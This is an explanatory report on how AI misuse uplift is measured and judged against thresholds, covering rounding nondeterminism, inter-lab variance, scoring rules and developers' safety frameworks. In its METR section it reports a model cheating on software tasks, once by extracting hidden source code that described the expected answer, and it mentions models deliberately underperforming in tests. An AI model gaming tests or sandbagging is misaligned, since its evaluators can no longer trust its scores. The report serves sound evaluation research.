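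Whether an examiner's errors cancel also depends on whether uplift is measured as a difference or a ratio. An examiner who wrongly rejects half of all working weather stations cuts the success rates from 30 and 10 per cent to 15 and 5. The difference falls from 20 points to 10, but the ratio is still 3. If the examiner instead wrongly passes 5 of every hundred stations in each group, the rates rise to 35 and 15 per cent. The difference is still 20 points, but the ratio falls to about 2.3.

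### Different answers to the same prompt

The run component seems easy to eliminate on the model's side. A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the choice among them is. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should always produce the same text.

In practice, a model often gives different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes sending an open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens,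 New York" and 8 as "New York City".

The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of an addition can change the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers for each request. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks and therefore the text that follows, so one user's answer can depend on how busy the server is.

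Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that the order no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the improved version took 42 seconds for work that normally takes 26.

The experiment counted different texts and did not measure accuracy, and both versions of Feynman's birthplace are correct. But this kind of variation can also matter for scores. Messing cites work by Yuan and colleagues in which it caused accuracy to vary with a standard deviation of up to nine points, even at temperature zero.

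Identical outputs would give perfect repeatability, but they can make a score less informative. A model that answers a true-or-false question correctly 60 per cent of the time at normal temperature will always be right at temperature zero, and one that does so 40 per cent of the time will always be wrong. In one of Miller's examples, this rounding triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. In another, it also raises the average score from 67 to 75 per cent. Miller therefore advises evaluators to leave the temperature at the setting they want to study and reduce the noise by averaging several answers.

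### Different laboratories, same model

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* directly compares results from government institutes. In late 2024, the network's American, British and Singaporean members each tested Meta's open model Llama-3.1 405B on the same public benchmarks.

| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics problems, first results (% correct) | 89.9 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 96.4 ± 0.5 |
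| School mathematics problems, after correction (% correct) | 96.2 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 96.4 ± 0.5 |
| Reading comprehension (F1 score, out of 100) | 77.5 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

On the mathematics problems, the first results spanned 6.5 points, although all three institutes had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. They shared their code, read the transcripts together, and found that their software extracted the final answer differently and that they had given the model different token limits. After debugging, the spread fell to 1.6 points. Most of the disagreement had been systematic error, which more runs in Singapore would not have revealed.

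The reading results differ instead because the American team asked the model to reason first and spent time improving its prompt, while the other two teams gave only basic instructions. The institutes hadn't fixed the amount of prompt engineering in advance, so none of these choices was a mistake and the difference is definitional uncertainty. The standard deviation across the three scores is 4.7 points, over ten times the margins that the British and American teams reported. Three laboratories are too few to estimate the laboratory component well, but they are enough to show that those margins don't include it.

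Agreement after debugging is also weaker evidence than agreement between teams that have never spoken. Laboratories that share code can share its errors, and a systematic error common to every laboratory doesn't appear in the reproducibility standard deviation.

The network's second exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025). The third included simulated cyberattacks. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave two unnamed models ten attempts at each task. On one set of 79 tasks, one model had a mix of successes and failures at 57 per cent of the tasks, and the other at 49 per cent. A single attempt would have been a poor guide to either model's ability on many of these tasks.

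The uncertainty in the overall success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. This fits Miller's formula, in which extra attempts shrink W/K but not V. One model's average score fell by about 39 per cent as its temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, which is a good reason to treat temperature as one of the conditions of a result.

Seah and colleagues also used a language model to search the transcripts for faults in the test environment. It flagged failed attempts to reach the internet in almost all of the roughly 40 hard tasks and in very few easy ones. Some of the hard tasks may have been hard mainly because the environment lacked something they needed. If a task can't be solved in its environment, every attempt fails, so the result is perfectly repeatable.

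### Small samples

Inter-laboratory exercises and long cyber tasks are expensive, so evaluators often have little data on each task. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical method that AISI developed for tests with a nested structure, such as attempts within tasks and tasks within subjects. The method uses hierarchical Bayesian models, which estimate all the levels together. Like Hong and colleagues' pooled analysis of the Active Site trial, these models pull poorly measured results towards the average of their group.

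Suppose the success rates of similar tasks average 40 per cent with a standard deviation of 15 points, and a model succeeds at a new task in 3 of 5 attempts. The raw estimate is 60 per cent. The variance between tasks is 15² = 225, and the sampling variance of five attempts is about 0.4 × 0.6/5, or 480 squared points. The weight on the new result is

225/(225 + 480) = 0.32

and the combined estimate is 40 + 0.32 × 20, or about 46 per cent. If the model had succeeded in 60 of 100 attempts, the weight would be 0.90 and the estimate about 58 per cent.

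This is a better estimate than the raw rate if the new task belongs with the others. If the task is unusual and the AI model is especially dangerous on it, the method pulls the estimate down towards the rates for the other, harmless tasks until enough data accumulate. The method also can't recover a component of variation that the data don't contain. For example, an analyst can include a laboratory effect in the statistical model, but if the results come from only one laboratory, the estimated size of that effect will come almost entirely from the analyst's prior assumption.

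### When the scoring rule decides

In June 2026, METR (2026) published a result that depended more on the choice of scoring rule than on sampling error. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to find its time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which a model succeeds half the time. Time horizon does not measure misuse or uplift.

The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

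| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count it as success | Over 270 | Not given |

The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest. The interval around 11.3 hours excludes both other estimates, and the much wider interval around 71 hours excludes 11.3. Each interval describes the uncertainty under one rule, so neither accounts for the effect of choosing a different rule. More attempts would narrow each interval, but around a different value for each rule.

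Each rule for scoring cheating has a drawback. Counting it as failure can underestimate the model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that were most informative about the model's limit. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It based its conclusion that the model was not far beyond its rivals partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend.

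An uplift trial can run into the same problem. Suppose 30 of the teacher's 100 beginners with the chatbot build a weather station from the kit, and another 15 follow the chatbot's suggestion to have a finished one delivered. With p0 at 10 per cent, the uplift is 20 points if she counts the 15 as failures and 35 if she counts them as successes. If she leaves them out, the success rate is 30/85 and the uplift is about 25 points. Her choice depends on whether she wants to know how many people learn to build a station or how many end up with one.

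### What an uplift trial can repeat

Much of a trial is repeatable in principle. Another analyst can run the same calculations on the same data, and another panel can mark the same plans or samples. A researcher who has a snapshot of the model and the recorded conversations can also send it the same prompts again. None of this requires new participants, but even the results of the calculations may not match. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites evidence from the social and behavioural sciences that only about a third of reanalyses closely match the original results. When researchers test published claims on new data, about half hold up.

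A team can also repeat the whole trial with new people from the same population. This shows the random error in recruitment and assignment, but estimating the laboratory component requires a second team to run the trial elsewhere. For a study like Active Site's, that would mean another large laboratory trial, and two laboratories would still give only a very rough estimate.

Researchers can't repeat the trial with the same participants, because they are no longer novices after the first run. Zhang and colleagues had some of their novices switch between working with and without the model, which suits short, unrelated questions. In laboratory work, however, people can still use a technique they learned with the model's help after they lose access to it.

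As a result, a trial can't separate differences between people from luck. If 10 per cent of beginners succeed without the chatbot, each of them might have had a 10 per cent chance, or one in ten might have been certain to succeed and the rest certain to fail. Both possibilities give the same expected success rate and the same standard error, but the difference matters when misusers who fail can try again. After two independent attempts, 19 per cent would have succeeded in the first case and still only 10 per cent in the second. Testing the same beginners on another afternoon wouldn't show which is true, because they would have learned from the first.

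## Which uplift should an evaluator estimate, and can it be held to a threshold?

A trial repeated in many laboratories would still estimate only the quantity its designers chose, which may not be the one decision-makers need. Suppose 90 per cent of the people likely to attempt a harmful task are novices, 9 per cent are science graduates and 1 per cent work in specialist teams. When they use a model in their own way, the success rate rises from 1 to 3 per cent among novices, from 10 to 22 per cent among graduates and from 40 to 65 per cent among specialists. An evaluator could report at least four different uplifts for this model.

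| Target quantity | Formula | Question it answers | Value (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population average | Σ wᵢUᵢ | How many more of every hundred likely misusers would succeed? | 3.1 |
| Stated-user uplift | p1(k, B) − p0(k, B) | How much does the model help someone with skill k and budget B? | 12 |
| Highest uplift | M(B) − M₀(B) | How much does the model add to the best anyone could do with budget B? | 30 |
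| Protocol uplift | p1(P) − p0(P) | How does the model compare with others under published protocol P? | 8 |

In the population average, wᵢ is the share of misusers who belong to type i and Uᵢ is their uplift. The stated users in the example are the graduates. M(B) is the highest success rate anyone could achieve with the model at a cost of at most B, and M₀(B) is the highest rate without it. In the example, these are 75 and 45 per cent. The protocol fixes everything except the model. In the example, graduates follow set prompts in a plain chat window, and the model raises their success rate from 10 to 18 per cent. If the threshold is 10 percentage points, two of these quantities are above it and two are below, even without measurement error.

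### What each quantity requires

The population average is the natural choice for predicting harm. Trials can estimate the uplift for each type of user, but the weights used to average them have to come from another source, because nobody has a list of would-be attackers to sample from. The average can hide a small, dangerous group. In the example, specialists gain 25 points but contribute only 0.25 points to the average of 3.1, and one success by a specialist team might do more damage than many by novices.

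Access to a model may also change how many people try. If N0 people would attempt the task without the model and N1 with it, the number of extra successes is

N1p1 − N0p0 = N0(p1 − p0) + (N1 − N0)p1

Suppose 100 people would try without the model, with a 2 per cent success rate, and 150 would try with it, with a 6 per cent success rate. Of the seven extra successes, four come from uplift among the original 100 people and three from the 50 who would not otherwise have tried. No trial that assigns willing volunteers to two groups can measure the contribution of those 50.

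Stated-user uplift is the easiest of the four to estimate directly, because researchers can recruit people of the stated skill and give them the stated time and money. The researchers must still assume that the volunteers resemble misusers and that the safe task resembles the harmful one. The figure misleads when readers apply it to other users, because a result for novices with eight weeks gives little information about a funded team with a year.

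To estimate the highest uplift, an evaluator must decide which methods count and what resources each requires. Better elicitation may always exist, so the best results found with and without the model are only lower bounds on M(B) and M₀(B), and the difference between them could be too high or too low. The usual mistake is to treat the best result found so far as the most a misuser could achieve.

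OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) attempts this kind of estimate. Anyone can retrain a model whose weights they can download, so before releasing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity and compared the result with other models. The retrained model did worse than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its High thresholds in both fields. OpenAI concluded that the release might slightly raise the biological capability of open models but would not substantially advance it.

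This is stronger evidence about misuse than a test of the model as shipped, since OpenAI's staff probably had more skill and computing power than most misusers. It is still a lower bound on what retraining could achieve. The study compared models with each other, so it estimated something close to M(B) on a set of tests and did not measure how much a person would gain.

Protocol uplift can be the most reproducible of the four if the protocol specifies enough details and developers don't train their models to do well on it. It works well for ranking models and noticing changes. It is misleading as a forecast of what misusers will achieve, because they don't have to follow the protocol.

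In December 2026 OpenAI proposed a common measure for setting limits on AI capability. According to the Greek news site InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Although perplexity leaves out people, prompts and harnesses, InfoCom reports, citing TechCrunch, that OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki concedes that values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's published values, which come from its internal code.

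For decisions about safeguards, the best starting point is the stated-user uplift, estimated for several kinds of user. A trial can measure success rates both with and without the model, and the population average is built from such estimates. The highest uplift is useful as a warning of how far better elicitation might raise a result, and evaluators can use a protocol to track models between trials.

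### Description instead of a single number

In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson and colleagues doubt that uplift studies should aim to test a single number. They argue that formal hypothesis testing doesn't make sense here because people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and because outcomes are too hard to measure. They want researchers to describe how a model changes which mistakes people make, where they get stuck and how they respond to errors.

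Their own pilot illustrates the problem. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, five using only the internet and five also using OpenAI's o1. On the first attempt, three people with the model and one without it completed the work, a difference of 40 percentage points. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three, a difference of 20 points. A chemical test confirmed the protein for three people with the model and two without it, again a difference of 20 points. If the model had no effect, a first-attempt result at least as favourable to it would still occur by chance about 26 per cent of the time. Experts also helped people who were stuck, so these rates don't measure what the participants could have done alone.

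The observations were more informative because they revealed two problems that a success rate would not have. While developing the study, the team tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. This led the team to suggest that models could refuse to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory equipment. In the final version of the study, participants who used o1 complained that its long answers slowed them down.

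The case against numbers is weaker. Differences between people make an estimate less precise, but researchers can still use random assignment to estimate an average effect, and can estimate it well if the trial is large enough. Even the team's informal advice on sample size involves a probability. They suggest that if a determined misuser has only a 1 per cent chance of giving up after a failure, the group with the model should contain at least 100 people, so that researchers can observe successes that occur about 1 per cent of the time. A group of 100 would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one such success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A 95 per cent chance would require about 300 people.

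The team also argues that the use of uplift studies is "not currently a 'go/no-go' situation" requiring a single unambiguous answer. That may be true for regulators who want to understand a risk, but OpenAI had already committed in April 2025 to having safeguards in place before it deploys a model that reaches a High threshold. Someone therefore has to decide, yes or no, whether a given model has reached it. A rich description can help that person identify the conditions that matter, and can explain a failure, as the participants' notebooks did for cloning in Active Site's trial. But unless the quantity being estimated is stated, nobody else can check how that person got from the description to the decision.

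### Threshold wording

Developers' thresholds differ in whom the model helps, what the help is compared with, and whether a person is involved. The wording below comes from version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 3 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025), a voluntary way for developers to show they comply with the AI Act.

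| Threshold | Who gets the help | Compared with | Closest target quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: known chemical or biological weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Nothing stated | Stated-user uplift |
| Anthropic: novel chemical or biological weapons | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Recruiting a world-leading specialist, with the AI models of 2023 | Stated-user uplift |
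| OpenAI: High, biological and chemical | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 | Stated-user uplift, with near-maximal elicitation |
| OpenAI: Critical, cybersecurity | Nobody | Nothing | A capability of the model |
| Google DeepMind: CBRN uplift | Actors with low to medium resources | Reference scenarios | Population average, weighted by harm |
| EU code of practice | Misusers relevant to each scenario | Left to the developer | Depends on the developer's definition |

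These uplift thresholds rely on words such as "significantly" and "meaningful", and none of them specifies how many percentage points or what ratio would count. Both companies do use numbers in their thresholds for automated AI research. Anthropic's refers to models that could replace its researchers at no more than five times the cost, and OpenAI's refers to progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

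Even when two thresholds concern similar people, the choice of baseline can decide whether a model crosses them. Suppose 5 per cent of novices succeed with the tools of 2021, 9 per cent with the best models of 2023 and 17 per cent with a new model. The uplift is 12 percentage points over the 2021 baseline and 8 over the 2023 one, so the new model would cross a 10-point threshold only if the evaluator used the 2021 baseline.

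Anthropic's wording on novel weapons is unusual in requiring that the model be able to substitute for one of a few hundred experts. The test is therefore whether a team with the model does as well as a team with the expert. If hiring the expert would raise the team's chance of success by 40 percentage points and the model raises it by 20, the model gives large uplift but has not reached the threshold.

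Once a model reaches the threshold for known weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, whether by using the product or by stealing the weights. This standard accounts for safeguards and for how many people would try, so the relevant quantity is closer to a population average than to the uplift for one kind of user. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic does not commit unconditionally to following this recommendation. It does commit to maintaining protections that include filters, access controls and security measures.

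The comparison group can also affect who must approve a decision at Anthropic. The company's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer normally approve its risk assessments. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models already pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes High capability as amplifying existing pathways to severe harm and Critical capability as opening unprecedented ones. High therefore corresponds to uplift from a success rate above zero, and Critical to uplift from zero. But the Critical threshold for cybersecurity concerns what a model can do without human intervention, so a trial with people can't settle whether a model has reached it. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* raises concerns about the cyber thresholds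 and objects that OpenAI's document contains almost nothing about the evaluations.

Requirements for elicitation are similarly general. OpenAI aims to measure the full extent of a model's capabilities, although its biological threshold concerns novices. Together, these describe a novice with an expert's elicitation, which overstates what novices achieve on their own but allows for tools that a more skilled person might build for them. Google DeepMind tries to equip models with a harness like those others are likely to build. The EU code requires state-of-the-art elicitation that at least matches what the relevant misusers could manage, and a safety margin for uncertainty. The code comes closest to fixing a budget, but the developer still has to estimate those misusers' resources.

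Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. It relies instead on reasoned arguments, and admits that developers may disagree widely about what makes a good one. The details of elicitation also matter. In a 2024 compliance review, published on a page that Anthropic (2026) still updates, the company found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as taking the best of several answers, though it believed the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low.

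The wording may also change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its framework. Laws add further definitions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses one process to assess both "catastrophic" risks under California's law and "systemic" risks under the EU's AI Act.

### What "cannot rule out" means

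An evaluator can reach one of three verdicts about a threshold. If the lowest plausible uplift is above the threshold, the model has reached it. If the highest plausible uplift is below the threshold, the evaluator can rule out that the model has reached it. If the plausible range includes the threshold, the evaluator can't tell whether the model has reached it.

The third verdict can simply reflect a small study. Suppose a trial with 100 people in each group finds success rates of 14 and 10 per cent. The uplift is 4 points, with a 95 per cent interval from about −5 to 13, so the trial can't rule out 10 points. If the true uplift is 4 points, a trial would need about 460 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of ruling out 10. (Active Site's interval for its primary outcome ended below 10 points, so that trial did rule out such an uplift for its own novices and models.)

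Adding participants to a trial doesn't reduce uncertainty about elicitation. If better prompts and tools could add up to 7 points to the 4 that a trial measured, the highest plausible uplift is at least 11, however large the trial. An evaluator would have to test better elicitation, or find evidence that it could add less than 6 points. Similarly, if OpenAI can't overcome a model's deliberate underperformance in tests, its framework calls for a conservative upper bound on what the model could have scored.

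As evidence accumulates, a developer can move from judging that its evidence does not rule out a capability to judging that the model has it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that, based on internal evaluations and expert judgement, the company could not rule out Critical capability in its coming model, Astra. On 1 September, after further evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that the company now believed the model met the Critical threshold.

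It is often easier to show that a model has a capability than to rule it out. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber in November 2026, it rated the model Critical and reported that its researchers had used it to find 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla classed as high severity (CNA, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*). These discoveries are direct evidence of what the model can contribute to. If the researchers had found none, another team or harness might still have found some.

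Anthropic has had the same trouble with its threshold for automated AI research. In February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but warned that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published the kind of risk report it had promised for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. This makes the verdict matter somewhat less, because the company does part of the extra work either way.

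The effect of an uncertain verdict depends on who bears the burden of proof. If a developer must add safeguards unless it can show that its model is below a threshold, a weak study leads to more safeguards, which gives the developer a reason to run a better study. A weak study leads to fewer safeguards if the developer must add them only after someone shows that the model has reached the threshold. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took the more cautious approach by allowing deployment under the existing safeguards only if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

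### One threshold and six conditions

An evaluator may be able to decide whether a model exceeds a threshold without choosing one uplift to estimate. The table gives invented uplifts for three models under six conditions. In this example, a developer must strengthen its safeguards if uplift exceeds 10 percentage points.

| Condition | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, chat window, current safeguards | 0 | 1 | 14 |
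| Novice, chat window, no safeguards | 2 | 6 | 18 |
| Novice, good harness, no safeguards | 3 | 9 | 24 |
| Graduate, chat window, no safeguards | 4 | 12 | 21 |
| Graduate, good harness, no safeguards | 6 | 18 | 35 |
| Specialist team, good harness, no safeguards | 5 | 14 | 19 |

Under every condition, model A is below the threshold and model C is above it, so evaluators who disagree about which row is "the" uplift will still make the same decision about each model. This assumes that the six rows include the worst and best cases that matter. If a better harness would raise the graduates' uplift with model A from 6 to 12, evaluators who relied on the table would have been falsely reassured.

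Real values would have margins of error. If each were uncertain by 3 points either way, model A's highest plausible value would be 9 and model C's lowest would be 11, so both decisions would stand. A lucky pass is unlikely because the evaluator needs all six intervals to be below 10 to declare a model safe. But a single interval above 10 is enough to declare it over the threshold, so testing six conditions raises the risk of doing so by chance. If every true uplift were exactly 10 and the tests were independent, at least one 95 per cent interval would lie wholly above 10 about 14 per cent of the time (1 − 0.975⁶). The evaluator can reduce that risk by repeating the test in the row that exceeded the threshold.

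Model B is the difficult case because its uplift is below 10 points for novices and above 10 for graduates and specialists without safeguards. If the threshold concerns novices, model B has not reached it unless "novice" includes anyone with a science degree, as it might under OpenAI's definition. Larger trials would estimate the uplift in each row more precisely but wouldn't show which rows count toward the threshold.

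If the developer is still unsure which rows count, the decision depends on the cost of each mistake. Let q be the probability that uplift exceeds the threshold under conditions that misusers will really meet. Let C_miss be the cost of leaving out safeguards that were needed, and C_false the cost of adding safeguards that were not. Adding them has the lower expected cost when

q × C_miss > (1 − q) × C_false

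which is the same as

q > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Suppose the developer puts q at 30 per cent for model B, because graduates might find a way past the current safeguards. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the developer should add safeguards only when q is above 50 per cent, so it leaves them out. If a miss is 19 times as bad, the cut-off is 1/(1 + 19) = 5 per cent, so it adds them. A developer that adds safeguards whenever it can't rule out with 95 per cent confidence that uplift is above the threshold is acting as if a miss were about 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

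Needless safeguards can be expensive. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to its computing costs. Filters also block researchers with good reasons to ask. A miss, however, could kill many people. The formula is crude because it treats every miss as equally bad, whether uplift is 11 points or 35, and ignores the possibility that safeguards only partly work. But to use it, the developer has to state the values behind its decision, which a threshold alone can conceal.

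A developer can also change the conditions misusers face. CNA reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber only to a small group of vetted customers. If a developer gave the unrestricted version of model B only to vetted users, and the safeguards held for everyone else, most misusers would face conditions like those in the first row. The decision would then depend on how well the vetting and safeguards worked, which the developer can test separately.

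### What evaluators should disclose

Outsiders can check such a decision only if they know the conditions behind each figure. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew up in consultation with 23 experts, lists what developers should report about chemical and biological benchmark tests. The list includes the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the elicitation used, the number of runs, the uncertainty and any results under alternative conditions. Developers who compare the model with people should also report who the people were, how they were recruited and how their performance was obtained.

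In the items that bear on thresholds, McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state which results would rule a capability in or out, what evidence would overturn their conclusion and whether they registered these conditions in advance. They also ask developers to disclose any notable disagreement about the results and how much time they had to interpret them before deployment. If publishing details would help a misuser, developers can show them to an independent body, which publishes a statement instead. The standard covers the quality of reporting, so a developer could comply fully while reporting a poor test.

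*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets out the additional disclosures needed for trials with people. A claim should identify the population and task, the kind of access, the comparison, the outcome, the study period and the effect with its interval. The teacher would report that, among beginners with a kit and one afternoon, access to this version of the chatbot raised the share who built a working weather station by 20 percentage points (95 per cent interval 9 to 31) compared with web search alone. She should add that applying the result to other people, tasks or versions requires more evidence.

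Under the guidelines, researchers should also register their plan and report departures from it, choose subgroups in advance, and record how much each participant used AI. They should disclose support from AI companies, including free access to a model. These requirements make it harder for researchers to pick the most striking uplift after seeing the data.

The guidelines' significance threshold for new claims about the effects of AI, p < 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05, fits safety decisions less well. It reduces false alarms, but a trial would need about 59 per cent more participants to keep 90 per cent power. A trial of the same size would miss more real uplift, which may be the worse mistake. The guidelines partly address this by treating p-values as a continuous measure of evidence and by suggesting equivalence tests, which examine whether an effect is small enough to disregard. An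 evaluator who wants to rule out an uplift of 10 points or more needs an equivalence test, because failing to find a significant uplift is not evidence that uplift is below 10 points.

The guidelines also cite research showing that effects in the social and behavioural sciences are typically less than half as large when other teams repeat the studies. If the same were true of uplift trials, one trial could find an uplift of 15 points and a repeat by another team could find less than a 10-point threshold.

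### From uplift to the risk of an outbreak

Even when an uplift is well reported, evaluators have to estimate the resulting risk of harm before they can say whether 10 points is a sensible threshold. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to make that estimate before and after they learned the results of Active Site's trial.

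The respondents had expected an uplift of about 15 points, but the trial's estimate was slightly below zero. A developer who relied on their forecasts would have concluded that the models exceeded a 10-point threshold. Virologists were furthest from the result, with median forecasts of 30 per cent success without models and 40 per cent with them. Superforecasters were closest, with medians of 8 and 16 per cent. The groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

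The respondents also estimated the probability that people would, by accident or on purpose, cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of them answered again, knowing the trial's results. Their median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The estimates also moved closer together, but the respondents had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial's results, so the trial may not be the only reason.

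A modest revision is reasonable because the trial covered only novices, mid-2025 models and part of the work of making a virus, while the forecast covered every human cause of an outbreak, including laboratory accidents. The respondents also expected little change if the trial were repeated in 2026 with newer models. Their median forecast of the success rate in the group with models was 7 per cent, and half of the forecasts lay between 6 and 7.5 per cent.

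Parry and colleagues also asked what a higher success rate in a future trial would imply. The median risk was 0.3 per cent if 5 per cent of the group with models succeeded, 0.7 per cent if 25 per cent did, and 1.3 per cent if half did. Risk therefore rose by about 0.02 percentage points for each additional point of success, so a 10-point rise in success would add about 0.2 points to the yearly risk. If every such outbreak killed 100,000 people, that would mean an average of about 200 additional deaths a year.

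This is only a rough way to judge a threshold, because it combines median guesses from people who had just misjudged the trial. The respondents also treated the result as a sign of what AI in general could do by 2028, not as the effect of releasing one model. A developer that withheld its model would avoid only the part of the added risk for which misusers had no equally good alternative.
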